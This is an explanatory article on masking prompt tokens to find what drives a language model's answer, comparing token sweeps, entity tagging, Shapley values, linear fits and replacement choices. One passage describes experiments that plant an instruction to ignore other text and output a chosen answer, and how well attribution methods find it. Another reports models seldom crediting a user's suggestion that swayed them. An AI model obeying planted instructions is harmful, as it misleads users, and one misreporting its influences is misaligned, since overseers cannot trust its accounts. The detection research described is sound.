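# Masking input tokens to find what drives a language model's answer: one token at a time or named entities only

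## What masking an input token can show

People who study or rely on a large language model's answer often want to know which part of the prompt produced it, and masking is a common way to find out. The investigator hides part of the prompt, by deleting it, replacing it or blocking the model's access to it, then runs the model again and measures how much the answer changes. The method doesn't require a view of the model's inner workings, but the investigator must decide what to hide. Some investigators hide each token in turn, while others hide only names, which they find with an entity tagger, a program that picks out mentions of particular people, places and organisations and labels their type.

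Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, give an example that shows why the decision matters. The prompt is "Who is a famous African researcher in machine learning area?" and the model's answer is "Yoshua Bengio". Bengio is a famous machine-learning researcher, but he is Canadian. Their explanation is that "machine learning" has such a strong learned association with names like his that the model ignores "African". The ignored word is an overshadowed condition, and they use masking to hunt for it. (They report the error for the Qwen-Chat model, with "very famous" in the prompt, and use the shorter wording to explain their method.)

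### Tokens and the probability of an answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a post in the newsletter Mindful Modeler, uses the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which splits into eight tokens. The common words "Is", "this" and "the" are one token each, "Krusty" and "Krab" are two each, and the question mark is one.

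Given the tokens so far, the model computes a next-token distribution, which assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-5's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens. In the post's example, the most likely next token is "No", with a log-probability of −1.018, or a probability of about 36%. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean the token is more likely.

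Logarithms are convenient because most answers run to several tokens. The model writes them one at a time, and each depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. The probability of the whole answer is therefore a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ are the answer tokens before position $t$. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) trace this sum back to the prompt. The target output is the answer, or the single token of it, that the investigator chooses to track.

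Because each answer token also depends on earlier answer tokens, importance scores can understate the prompt's influence. Once a model has written "Yoshua", the next word is almost certain to be "Bengio" whatever the prompt was, so the prompt influences the full name almost entirely through the first name. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured this effect on 120 factual questions, using the model's gradients instead of masking. The model's own earlier output received 29% of the total importance and the question only 25%. Concluding from this that the question hardly mattered would confuse what helps predict the next token with what in the prompt led to the answer, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. To avoid it, the investigator keeps the original answer in place, masks only the prompt, and recomputes the answer's probability.

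That remedy has a drawback for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A word in the prompt may affect the answer indirectly, by shaping the reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) points out that methods miss this indirect influence if they add up only the prompt's direct influence at each step.

### Would the model have answered differently?

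Masking part of a prompt can show whether the model would have given the same answer without it. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) connects this idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that agree in every circumstance but one and credits the difference in outcome to that circumstance. Language models suit this method unusually well because an investigator can rerun the same model on the same prompt minus one word, which is not possible with historical events.

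Evidence so far suggests that asking a model what influenced it is unreliable, though it takes less compute than masking. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) examined cases in which a user's suggested answer had influenced the model. Nine of eleven frontier models credited the suggestion in only 1–31% of them. Training a model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning raised the balanced accuracy of its attributions there to 0.74, but attributions in its final answer stayed at 0.50, which is chance.

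The counterfactual question is easy to confuse with two related ones. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish attribution to the input, to the training data and to the model's internal components. They argue, correctly, that all three use much the same techniques, which probably adds to the confusion.

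Masking might show that "machine learning" drives the answer "Yoshua Bengio", but it can't show why the model connects the phrase with the man, which depends on the training data. To study such connections, Zhang, Li and colleagues used OLMo, whose training corpus is public, so they could count mentions in it. When they asked OLMo for outstanding male nurses, its list included a soccer player and a woman. The corpus had 112,177 mentions on the female side of the comparison and 5,124 on the male side. These counts show only a correlation. A direct test would remove examples from the training data and retrain the model, with a separate training run for each removal.

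Training data can also distort the masking result. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, describe a prompt that includes a correct passage of software documentation. If the model learned the same fact in training, it answers correctly with or without the passage, and the passage scores close to zero, as an irrelevant one would. To see how much this matters, they ranked passages by importance for a base model and for a version fine-tuned on some of the same knowledge. With Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.36 to 0.43 across the four methods they tried, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning changes more than the facts a model has learned, so the overlap in knowledge may not account for all of the disagreement. Still, a low score shows only that this model, as trained, did not need this text for this answer.

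Circuit analysis looks for the parts of the network that compute the output. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, uses it to study where in the network information travelled. If masking "African" changes nothing, the word made no difference to the answer. Masking the prompt cannot show whether the network barely represented the word or represented it well in the early layers and overrode it later.

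### The four choices in a masking study

Covert and colleagues found that 26 explanation methods differ in only three ways: how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise each feature's influence. Their standard example of a feature is something like a patient's age, which has its own column in a table. Text isn't already divided into features like this, so a masking study of a prompt involves a fourth choice: whether the unit is a word-piece, a name or a sentence, and which of those units are worth trying.

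**The candidate set** is the list of tokens or spans (runs of adjacent tokens) the investigator decides to mask. Sequential masking masks one token at a time in reading order, until the prompt ends or some test is met. Zhang, Li and colleagues used the version with a stopping test in their main experiments and compared it with candidates from four entity taggers in an appendix. The African-researcher prompt has eleven tokens to try if each word and the question mark are one token each.

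| Strategy | What it masks, in order | Model runs, including the unmasked one |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential masking, full sweep | Who, is, a, famous, African, researcher, in, machine, learning, area, ? | 12 |
| Sequential masking, if the test stops at "African" | Who, is, a, famous, African | 6 |
| Entity tagger with a label for nationalities and similar groups | African | 2 |
| Entity tagger for people, places and organisations only | possibly nothing | 1 |

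The last two rows show what a tagger might return, since taggers use different labels and make mistakes. "Machine learning" names a field of study rather than a particular person, place or organisation, so most taggers would pass over it. An investigator with a suitable tagger would therefore mask the ignored word on the first attempt and never test the phrase that supposedly made the model ignore it. One compromise between masking every token and masking only named entities is to drop punctuation and formatting tokens and keep the rest, as Admoni and colleagues do.

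**The replacement** is whatever takes the place of the hidden text. Deleting "African" leaves an ordinary question, but deleting "is" leaves "Who a famous African researcher", and the model may react to the broken grammar rather than the missing word. Text unlike anything in training is called an out-of-distribution input, and it is a persistent concern with masking. Replacing "African" with "Canadian" keeps the sentence natural but changes the question, and Bengio is a correct answer to the new one.

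**The score** measures the change. In the procedure that Bau Lab teaches, one records the probability of the output on the full prompt, masks a token, and subtracts the new probability from the old. With log-probabilities, the leave-one-out score of token $i$ is

$$s_i = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt with token $i$ masked. Some invented figures show how it behaves. Let the model give "Yoshua Bengio" a probability of 0.40 on the full prompt, 0.02 with "machine learning" masked as a single span, and 0.45 with "African" masked. The phrase then scores about 3.0. "African" scores about −0.12, which means that the word was pushing against the wrong answer, as it should, but far too weakly to prevent it.

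Large scores show what drove the answer, here "machine learning", while an overshadowed condition shows up as a small score on a word that should have had a large one. Words like "A" and "is" will probably score near zero too, but those scores are harmless, so a low score alone cannot identify a condition the model wrongly ignored. That also requires some idea of which words should matter, and restricting the candidates to named entities is one crude way to supply it. Zhang, Li and colleagues use a more elaborate test, which compares the model's next-token distributions with and without the masked token.

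Masking one token at a time can miss the effect of words that work together. With "machine" masked, "learning area" might still be enough for the model to answer "Bengio", and the same could hold for "machine area" with "learning" masked. Each token would then have a low score even though the pair decides the answer. One solution is to mask the pair as a span. Another is to compute the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages a token's effect over many combinations of the other tokens. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* estimates that this takes at least a couple of hundred calls to the model. A third is to look for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the answer.

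Nguyen similarly argues that an importance score has no fixed meaning until its author specifies the quantity being explained, the target output, the process that generated that output, the parts of the input that can receive credit, and what stays fixed. That seems right, especially for the parts that can receive credit, because a token outside the candidate set gets no score, which a careless reader can easily mistake for a score of zero.

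### From grey squares to erased words

The technique came to text from image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus tested whether an image classifier was recognising the object in a picture or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and changed the classifier's top answer to "tennis ball".

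*Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi, early 2016) measured how omitting a word changes a network's internal summary of a sentence. Its omission score compared, for example, the summary of "the black dog is running" with the summary of the same sentence without "black". The paper applied the score to two linked networks, one trained to predict the image that a caption described and the other to predict the next word. The image network's summary changed mostly when nouns were removed and, less strongly, when adjectives were. The next-word network's summary changed when almost any kind of word was removed, and it was more sensitive than the image network's to prepositions and determiners. These were small networks of a kind that today's language models have replaced, and the score measured changes in an internal state, not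 in an answer. Even so, masking only names would have missed much of what affected the next-word network.

In December 2016, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky published *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, which used a version much closer to current practice. They erased a word from a film review and computed the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. "Masterpiece" had the highest score for two of their three models. They also looked at words whose removal improved the prediction, such as "revelatory" in a negative review that began "flat, but with a revelatory performance". The word had evidently pushed the classifier towards the wrong label.

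The same paper describes a search for the smallest set of words whose erasure flips a decision. An exact search has to consider every combination of words, or about $10^{36}$ combinations for a hotel review of 120 words, the average length in the paper's data. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second model by reinforcement learning to find an approximate answer. Their classifiers chose from a short, fixed list of labels, and for the erasure scores the correct label was known in advance. But a language model that answers "Yoshua Bengio" could have given many other replies, and the investigator is usually studying a wrong answer.

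## Masking every token in turn

An investigator with no theory about which words matter can try all of them. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, a full sweep works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and record its answer, along with the log-probability of that answer.
2. Mask the first token and leave the others alone.
3. Run the model on the masked prompt with the original answer kept in place, and record the answer's new log-probability.
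4. Subtract the new figure from the old one to get the token's leave-one-out score.
5. Put the token back, mask the next one, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the prompt ends.
6. Rank the tokens by score.

Each token is put back before the next one is masked. Otherwise the prompt would shrink with each step, and a token's score would depend on which tokens had already been removed.

For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the sweep needs $n + 1$ runs, one with the full prompt and one with each token masked. Each run is a single forward pass through the network. The model doesn't have to write its answer again, because one pass over the prompt and the original answer gives the probability of every answer token. A 12-token prompt takes only 13 passes, but a 10,000-token prompt, such as a question with a few long documents attached, takes 10,001.

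The passes also get longer. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, put the cost of a pass at about two arithmetic operations per model parameter per token. For a model with $P$ parameters, masking single tokens then costs

$$2P\,n(n-1)$$

operations. (This leaves out the answer's own tokens, and treats the unmasked run as free because the model has already done it in answering.) With 70 billion parameters, the short prompt needs about 18 trillion operations and the long one about 14 quintillion. The long prompt has 833 times as many tokens and costs about 757,500 times as much. The runs don't depend on each other, so someone with enough hardware can do them all at once, but the total amount of computation stays the same.

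### Stopping at the first token that passes

Stopping at the first token that passes some test can reduce the number of runs. If exactly one token passes, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the prompt, the search takes on average about half as many runs as a full sweep. If no token passes, the search must still mask every token.

Stopping early can make the result depend on word order. Suppose the search stops at the first score above 0.5, and the question is "Who is a famous African researcher in machine learning area?" If "famous" scores 0.6 and "learning" scores 2.0, a full sweep would rank "learning" higher. The early-stopping search masks "Who", "is", "a" and "famous" in turn, then stops after five runs, counting the unmasked one, before it reaches "learning". If the question is reworded as "In machine learning, who is a famous African researcher?" and the scores stay roughly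 the same, the search returns "learning" instead, even though the model treated both questions alike.

False alarms make this worse in long prompts. If each irrelevant token has a 2% chance of passing the test by accident, a search has a 92% chance of reaching the fifth token without a false alarm, but only a 37% chance of reaching the fiftieth. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also misses weaker effects.

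Early stopping therefore makes sense if the investigator wants any token that passes, but much less if they want the most important one. Even when any passing token will do, the search would find only the earlier of two overshadowed conditions in a prompt.

### Pieces of words

Masking a token that is only part of a word may hide very little. If a tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits "Bengio" into "Ben" and "gio", a model can easily predict the rest of the name from "Yoshua Ben". Each piece then gets a low score even if the whole name determines the answer.

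An example from PIZZA, an open-source library for masking prompts made by the AI interpretability company Leap, shows how hard such scores are to read. In the prompt, Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", then John enters the room and has to guess what the box contains. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, got this wrong. PIZZA gave "apple" a score of 0.36. It split "pencils" into "pen", "cil" and "s" and gave each piece 0.09, no higher than the quotation marks around the word.

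The low scores might mean that the model ignored the label, which would explain its mistake. But they might also mean that no single piece was worth much: delete "cil" and the label reads "pens", which is still a sensible thing for John to expect. Masking the whole word would help to tell these explanations apart. (The split itself is uncertain too. OpenAI's tokeniser was not available to Leap, so PIZZA used the one from the older GPT-2.)

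The same example ends with the instruction "Answer in 1 word", and Leap noticed that this seemed to matter more than what was in the box. This is true only of the instruction's four tokens combined, since they score between 0.14 and 0.31 individually and "apple" scores higher than any of them. Leap then changed the instruction and got a better answer, so treating the four tokens as a unit was probably right.

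Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) also object in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* that a tokeniser's units can be too fine. Masking whole words is an easy improvement and takes fewer runs, about $0.75n$ by Leap's estimate, or 7,500 for the 10,000-token prompt. It doesn't solve the problem for names of several words, though, because a model can guess "Bengio" from "Yoshua" just as it can guess "gio" from "Ben". Those names need to be masked as spans, which is one reason to use an entity tagger.

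### Clues that duplicate or need each other

Words can be redundant with each other even when they aren't adjacent. Suppose a prompt asks for the name of a city and mentions both the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 with both clues, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.20 with neither. Using plain probabilities for simplicity, each clue has a leave-one-out score of 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. These scores make both clues look unimportant, even though masking both lowers the probability by 0.70.

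The leave-one-out scores correctly show that the model would have answered almost as confidently without the mention of the Eiffel Tower, but not that it would have done so without both clues.

The Shapley value avoids this by adding the clues one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each contributes. If the Eiffel Tower comes first, it raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.88. If it comes second, it raises it from 0.88 to 0.90. Its Shapley value is

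$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.88 - 0.20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.90 - 0.88) = 0.35$$

and the other clue gets the same. The two values add up to 0.70, which is exactly the difference that the clues make together.

In the opposite case, two pieces of text matter only in combination. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "Who is taller, Alice or Charlie?" with a prompt stating that Alice is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither fact answers the question alone. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 with both facts, and 0.20 with only one or neither, because it then usually replies that it can't tell. Each fact has a leave-one-out score of 0.70. Masking one at a time finds both facts, but their scores add up to 1.40, twice the effect of masking the pair.

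The opposite test, which Wang and colleagues call single text contribution, masks everything except one fact. It would miss both facts, since neither raises the probability on its own. The table compares the two cases with a third, in which the clues' effects add up.

| Case | Both clues | Either alone | Neither | Leave-one-out score of each | Effect of each on its own | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
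| Clues duplicate each other | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Clues add up | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Clues work only together | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The Shapley value is the same in every row, so it can't distinguish the cases. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that the Shapley value divides a combination's effect equally among its members. When the clues duplicate each other, adding their separate effects of 0.68 each would raise the probability from 0.20 to an impossible 1.56. The actual probability is 0.90, so the combination has an effect of −0.66. The Shapley value assigns half of that to each clue, which gives 0.68 − 0.33 = 0.35. When the clues work only together, neither has an effect of its own, and each is assigned half of 0.70, which is also 0.35.

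An investigator who cares about the difference should therefore look at the combined effect itself, or at least report leave-one-out scores next to Shapley values. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) computes an effect for every set of words in the input. For an input of $n$ words, this takes $2^n$ masked inputs, although only a small share of the sets turn out to matter much.

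Real prompts often contain duplicated information, especially when a search system adds several documents on one subject. Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates before computing leave-one-out scores. That won't catch everything, because two passages can support the same answer without looking alike. Wang and colleagues imagine a prompt about the television series *Andor* that contains both a genuine sentence giving the release date of its second season and a planted instruction to ignore everything else and output that date. Masking either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so someone looking for the planted instruction could easily miss it.

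Their experiment shows how badly leave-one-out can perform. They took documents averaging more than 10,000 words, inserted a malicious instruction in five random places, and confirmed that it made Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, give a chosen wrong answer. Then they cut each document into 100-word passages and ranked the passages with each method. Across three sets of documents, 17–21% of the top-ranked passages were malicious with leave-one-out, compared with 68–79% with estimated Shapley values.

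Single text contribution did better still, at 94–98%, and took about five seconds, compared with 418 to 1,043 seconds for the Shapley estimates. But this was close to an ideal case for the method, because one copy of the instruction was usually enough to mislead the model. The method would find nothing on the question about Alice and Charlie.

Leave-one-out has the same weakness with larger units. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case with three cooperating AI agents whose contributions had reference values of 3, 11 and 0. Leave-one-out gave values of 0, 8 and 0, so the first agent received no credit.

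### Estimating Shapley values and fitting linear models

With more than two tokens, the Shapley value of token $i$ averages over every subset $R$ of the other tokens:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{R \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(R \cup \{i\}) - v(R)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens, $|R|$ is the number of tokens in $R$, and $v(R)$ is the probability of the answer when only the tokens in $R$ remain. The fraction weights each subset as if the tokens were added in a random order.

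An exact calculation needs a run for each of the $2^n$ subsets, which is feasible for a handful of large units. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) studied prompts with five components and ran all 32 combinations. But twelve tokens already need 4,096 runs, and for 10,000 tokens the number of runs has 3,011 digits.

Investigators usually avoid this problem by sampling. They add the tokens to an empty prompt one at a time in random order and record how much the answer's probability changes at each step. They repeat this with several random orders and average the changes for each token. Each order takes about as many model runs as masking every token in turn, though many of the prompts are shorter.

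A few shuffles give only a rough estimate. In the Paris example, the Eiffel Tower contributes either 0.68 or 0.02, depending on which clue comes first, so a single shuffle is always off by 0.33. The typical error falls with the square root of the number of shuffles, to about 0.15 after five and 0.03 after a hundred. Wang and colleagues used five shuffles in the experiment with planted instructions to keep the amount of computation comparable with their own method's. More shuffles would presumably have improved the Shapley result.

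They also suggest averaging only the largest changes, such as the top 20%. With enough shuffles, each clue in the Paris example then scores about 0.68, and each fact in the question about heights scores about 0.70. This makes sense for finding every text that could have mattered, but the scores are no longer Shapley values and don't add up to the total effect.

If the investigator compares freshly generated answers instead of tracking the probability of a fixed one, the same subset can give different results on different runs because the outputs are random. *llmSHAP* (2025) shows that the Shapley values may then fail to add up to the total. Storing the first result for each subset and reusing it restores the correct sum, but the values then depend on what the model happened to generate the first time. *TokenShapley* (2025) instead attributes the answer using a nearest-neighbour model, which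 looks up similar examples. Shapley values for such a model take far less time to compute, but they describe the language model only as well as the nearest-neighbour model imitates it.

Fitting a linear model often takes less computation than sampling Shapley values. LIME (2016) masks many random combinations of tokens, records the answer's probability each time, and fits a weighted sum that predicts this probability based on which tokens were left unmasked. Each token's weight is its score. ContextCite (2024) adapted this method to language models. It uses Lasso regression, which sets most small weights to zero, so it can work with few runs if only a few parts of the prompt matter.

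Fitting a line to the four probabilities in the Paris example gives each clue a weight of 0.35, the same as its Shapley value. But the line fits poorly, predicting a probability for "Paris" of 1.065 with both clues, which is impossible, and 0.365 with neither, instead of the actual 0.20. ContextCite avoids impossible predictions by converting the probabilities to log-odds before fitting the line. Its model is still linear, though, and a weighted sum can't fully describe clues that duplicate each other.

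| Method | Runs for $n$ tokens | 12 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sweep | $n + 1$ | 13 | 10,001 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | 4,096 | a number with 3,011 digits |
| Shapley values from five shuffles | $5(n-1) + 2$ | 57 | 49,997 |
| ContextCite, default setting | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The 64 runs in the last row can identify which of 10,000 tokens matter only if very few of them do. Wang and colleagues raised the number to 500 for their long documents. With 500 runs, 72–90% of ContextCite's top passages were malicious. This was somewhat better than the Shapley estimates, and ContextCite used a similar amount of computation or less.

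### Reducing the number and cost of runs

In the usual kind of language model, a transformer, the computation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Masking token 500 therefore leaves the computation for the first 499 unchanged, so the program can store it from the unmasked run and reuse it. In theory, this halves the work of a full sweep. Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times, with no change in the scores beyond rounding error.

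Their other ways to reduce computation are approximations. One is to have a smaller model from the same family compute the scores for the large model's answer. They tested this with Llama models from 2024 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. Sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. Small models from a different family did somewhat worse.

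This is good evidence that a small model can find the sentence that contains the answer. It is weaker evidence about the large model's errors, because the small model may not share the mistaken association between two words that caused them. Its scores would then be a poor guide to why the large model went wrong.

Another approximation is to mask large chunks first and look inside only the important ones. Liu and colleagues mask each paragraph in turn, keep the few with the highest scores, and then mask the sentences within those. They assume that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and on HotpotQA the correlation between the two was 0.97.

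By their formula, the savings would be even larger for single tokens, although they didn't test units that small. If an investigator divides the 10,000-token prompt into 100 equal chunks and keeps the best two, the search needs about 300 runs, two-thirds of which process only 199 tokens each. This takes about 1/97 as much computation as a full sweep.

Liu and colleagues combined their methods to make the calculation more than 300 times faster. They also compared the rankings with passages people had marked as important. At that speed, the agreement was 10% lower than with exact leave-one-out scores.

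Monteiro Paes and colleagues also work from coarse to fine in their method, MExGen, but they use spaCy, a text-processing library, to divide the text into linguistic units: paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. One of their examples asks where Beyoncé was born and supplies two sentences about her. Without the second sentence, the model replies that the answer is "not in the context". MExGen therefore divides that sentence into "Born", "and", "raised", "in Houston" and a final phrase about her rise to fame, and keeps the first sentence whole. It divides a unit further only if the unit's score is among the top few and exceeds a threshold. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they leave the low-scoring sentences in the prompt, so the model still receives the surrounding context when they mask individual words.

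They tried three ways of scoring these units: leave-one-out, a Shapley value that considers only nearby units, and a version of LIME that never masks more than three units at once. Their LIME needs about five or ten runs per unit, while the original defaults to thousands, however short the text. To compare the rankings, they deleted the top units until a fifth of the tokens were gone and measured how much the output changed. Leave-one-out came within about 10% of the best of the three in all eight pairings of model and dataset, and was usually much closer.

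That result is very different from the 17–21% in Wang and colleagues' experiment, most likely because of duplication. Wang and colleagues deliberately planted five copies of the same fact, while Monteiro Paes and colleagues used news articles and short encyclopaedia passages, which seldom repeat a fact that often. Simple leave-one-out scores may therefore be good enough for ordinary, non-repetitive text.

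PIZZA includes a similar search called hierarchical perturbation, which Leap compares to a binary search with a threshold. It masks large, overlapping chunks, splits those that score above the threshold into smaller ones, and repeats. Leap expects this to take a fraction of $n$ runs when about a tenth of the tokens matter. If the threshold is zero and every token in the prompt matters, it could take $4n$ runs (40,000 for the long prompt) or more. Leap has published no benchmarks, so the savings in practice are unclear.

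Coarse-to-fine searches detect duplicated clues more reliably when the clues are in the same chunk. If the mentions of the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France are in one chunk, masking it reveals their full effect of 0.70, which a token-by-token sweep would miss. If they are in different chunks, each chunk scores 0.02 and the search may discard both. These searches are also unsuited to finding an overshadowed condition, because it would be in the low-scoring parts of the prompt that they discard.

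Wang and colleagues deal with separated clues by computing Shapley values for the chunks, which is practical because there are never many chunks at a time. With five shuffles per round, their search needs roughly 290 runs to find five passages among 200, while estimating every passage's Shapley value directly needs about 1,000. In the experiment with planted instructions, 94–98% of the passages it found were malicious. Single text contribution did practically as well in a few seconds, but the slower search can also find texts that work only together.

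Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid most of the runs by predicting what masking would do. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that assign a weight to each earlier token and pass on information from it in proportion. Averaging these weights gives a quick importance score, but for some models it is quite inaccurate. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn how far to rely on each head:

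$$\tau_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{h,i}$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the score of token $i$, $a_{h,i}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives it while the model writes the answer, and $\theta_h$ is the learned coefficient for that head. To find the coefficients, they masked each of 2,000 examples in 32 random ways and fitted the formula to the changes in the answer's probability.

The training takes about 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a new prompt takes less than half as long as a single pass. Masking every token in turn would use more passes than the training by the seventh prompt if each prompt has 10,000 tokens, but only after almost 5,000 prompts if each has 12. The scores were about as accurate as those from linear models fitted separately to each prompt using many masked runs.

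In one example, a model reads a report of an American football game and states the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. The learned scores highlight words related to that statement, while averaged attention ranks a seemingly arbitrary token highest. The method needs access to the attention weights, which companies with closed models don't normally provide. Training masks about half of the tokens at a time, so the scores reflect a token's average effect when much of the prompt is masked, which can differ from its leave-one-out score in the full prompt.

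In November 2026, a theoretical result showed that the number of runs doesn't have to grow with the length of the prompt. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, replace the choice between masking a token and keeping it with a dial that gradually reduces the model's attention to it. They turn the dials for all the tokens together in random combinations, measure how the answer's log-probability responds, and work out every leave-one-out score from the results. To keep the error in proportion to a small number $\varepsilon$, they need on the order of

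$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

evaluations of the model, or $n$ if that is smaller. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the formula gives about 215, before a constant factor, whether the prompt has 10,000 tokens or a million. Each evaluation is more work than an ordinary pass, because it also tracks how the response bends as the dials turn.

The guarantee depends on what they call stability, which roughly means that interactions between tokens contribute less the more tokens they involve. They also proved that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do substantially better for all stable models. The method aims to reproduce leave-one-out scores, so even a perfect estimate would give the two Paris clues 0.02 each. Their one experiment used Llama 3.2 1B and a prompt with 12 short documents, only one of which contained the answer. The measurements were consistent with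 stability. As they acknowledge, though, masking each document in turn may be faster when there are so few.

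## What to put in place of a masked token

Every score in the previous section compares the full prompt with a masked version, so it depends on what the investigator puts in place of the masked token. An ideal replacement would remove the word's information and change nothing else, but none of the usual options quite does this. The table shows what each option does to "Who is a famous African researcher in machine learning area?" when the investigator masks "African".

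| Option | What the model receives | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Who is a famous researcher in machine learning area? | Later words move up one position |
| Mask symbol | The same question with a special symbol instead of "African" | The symbol may be unfamiliar to the model |
| Neutral word | Who is a famous human researcher in machine learning area? | The new word has a meaning of its own |
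| Sampled alternative | Who is a famous Canadian researcher in machine learning area? | The question has different correct answers |
| Averaging | Many such questions, one for each alternative | Words that are easy to guess score close to zero |
| Noise | The original question with "African" blurred | Some of the hidden content remains |
| Blocking attention | The original question, but later words can't draw on "African" | The other words get more attention |

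### Deletion and neutral words

Deletion works better for "African" than for the rest of the question. Deleting "famous" leaves the ungrammatical "a African researcher". Deleting "researcher" leaves "Who is a famous African in machine learning area?", where "African" has become a noun. Deleting "machine" makes the question seem to be about education. Deleting a word can therefore also change the meaning of the words around it.

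A neutral word keeps the sentence's structure. "Human" is a reasonable substitute for "African", since all researchers are human, although "human researcher" could also mean someone who studies humans. "Some" could replace "machine learning". But "who" and "in" have no obvious neutral substitutes, so a full sweep can't rely on neutral words alone. (Names are easier, because a placeholder such as "a person" can stand in for them.)

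### When the masked prompt looks strange

Out-of-distribution inputs, such as a prompt with broken grammar, can inflate leave-one-out scores. If replacing "is" with an unfamiliar symbol lowers the probability of "Yoshua Bengio" from 0.40 to 0.25, "is" scores about 0.47. The word gives almost no information about who the researcher is, so most of that score presumably comes from the text being strange. If "famous" scores 0.60 with the same symbol, most of its score could have the same cause.

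One control that helps with this is to mask some text that can't matter and compare the two results. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use it in *Positions Are Not Facts*, a study of outdated records in a model's stored context. Whenever they hide a record, they also run a version that hides the same number of tokens from an unrelated note. The comparison is only fair if both gaps are equally unusual for the model, which is hard to guarantee.

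Google's BERT and its relatives learned by filling in blanks, many of them marked with a mask symbol, so the symbol is a less unusual input for them than for most generative models. Their training usually hides 12% or 15% of the tokens, according to *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023). Most generative models learned to predict the next token of ordinary text instead, and their training did not use mask symbols.

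*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* claims that replacing a word with a mask token removes its meaning without introducing out-of-distribution artefacts, on the grounds that this is standard practice for text. But the 50 models in that paper are generative, and the "mask token" was whichever special symbol each model had. For Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, it was the symbol for an unknown word. For many Qwen models, it was a padding symbol that also marks the end of a text. A model that has learned to treat this symbol as the end of a document might process "Who is a famous" as the end of one text and "researcher in machine learning area?" as the start of another.

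The symbol varied with model size even within the Qwen3 family. The 8B and 14B models had a padding symbol meant for images, while the smaller and larger ones had the end-of-text marker, so part of any difference between these models could come from the symbol. The paper also finds that changes in a prompt's formatting affect larger models less. The symbol probably doesn't explain that finding, since it also holds for Qwen2.5, where all sizes had the same symbol.

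Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, argue that mask symbols and deletions are both unnatural for models that predict the next token. They tested two versions of Gemma-2B, a small Google model from 2024, one fine-tuned to classify film reviews and the other instruction-tuned for general use. For each version, they measured how improbable 200 ordinary sentences from film reviews were under the model, and set a threshold that only the most improbable 1% exceeded. Then they replaced between 10% and 50% of the tokens and counted how many altered sentences exceeded the threshold. The ranges below cover three ways of choosing which tokens to replace.

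| Replacement | Fine-tuned for film reviews | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Unknown-word symbol | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
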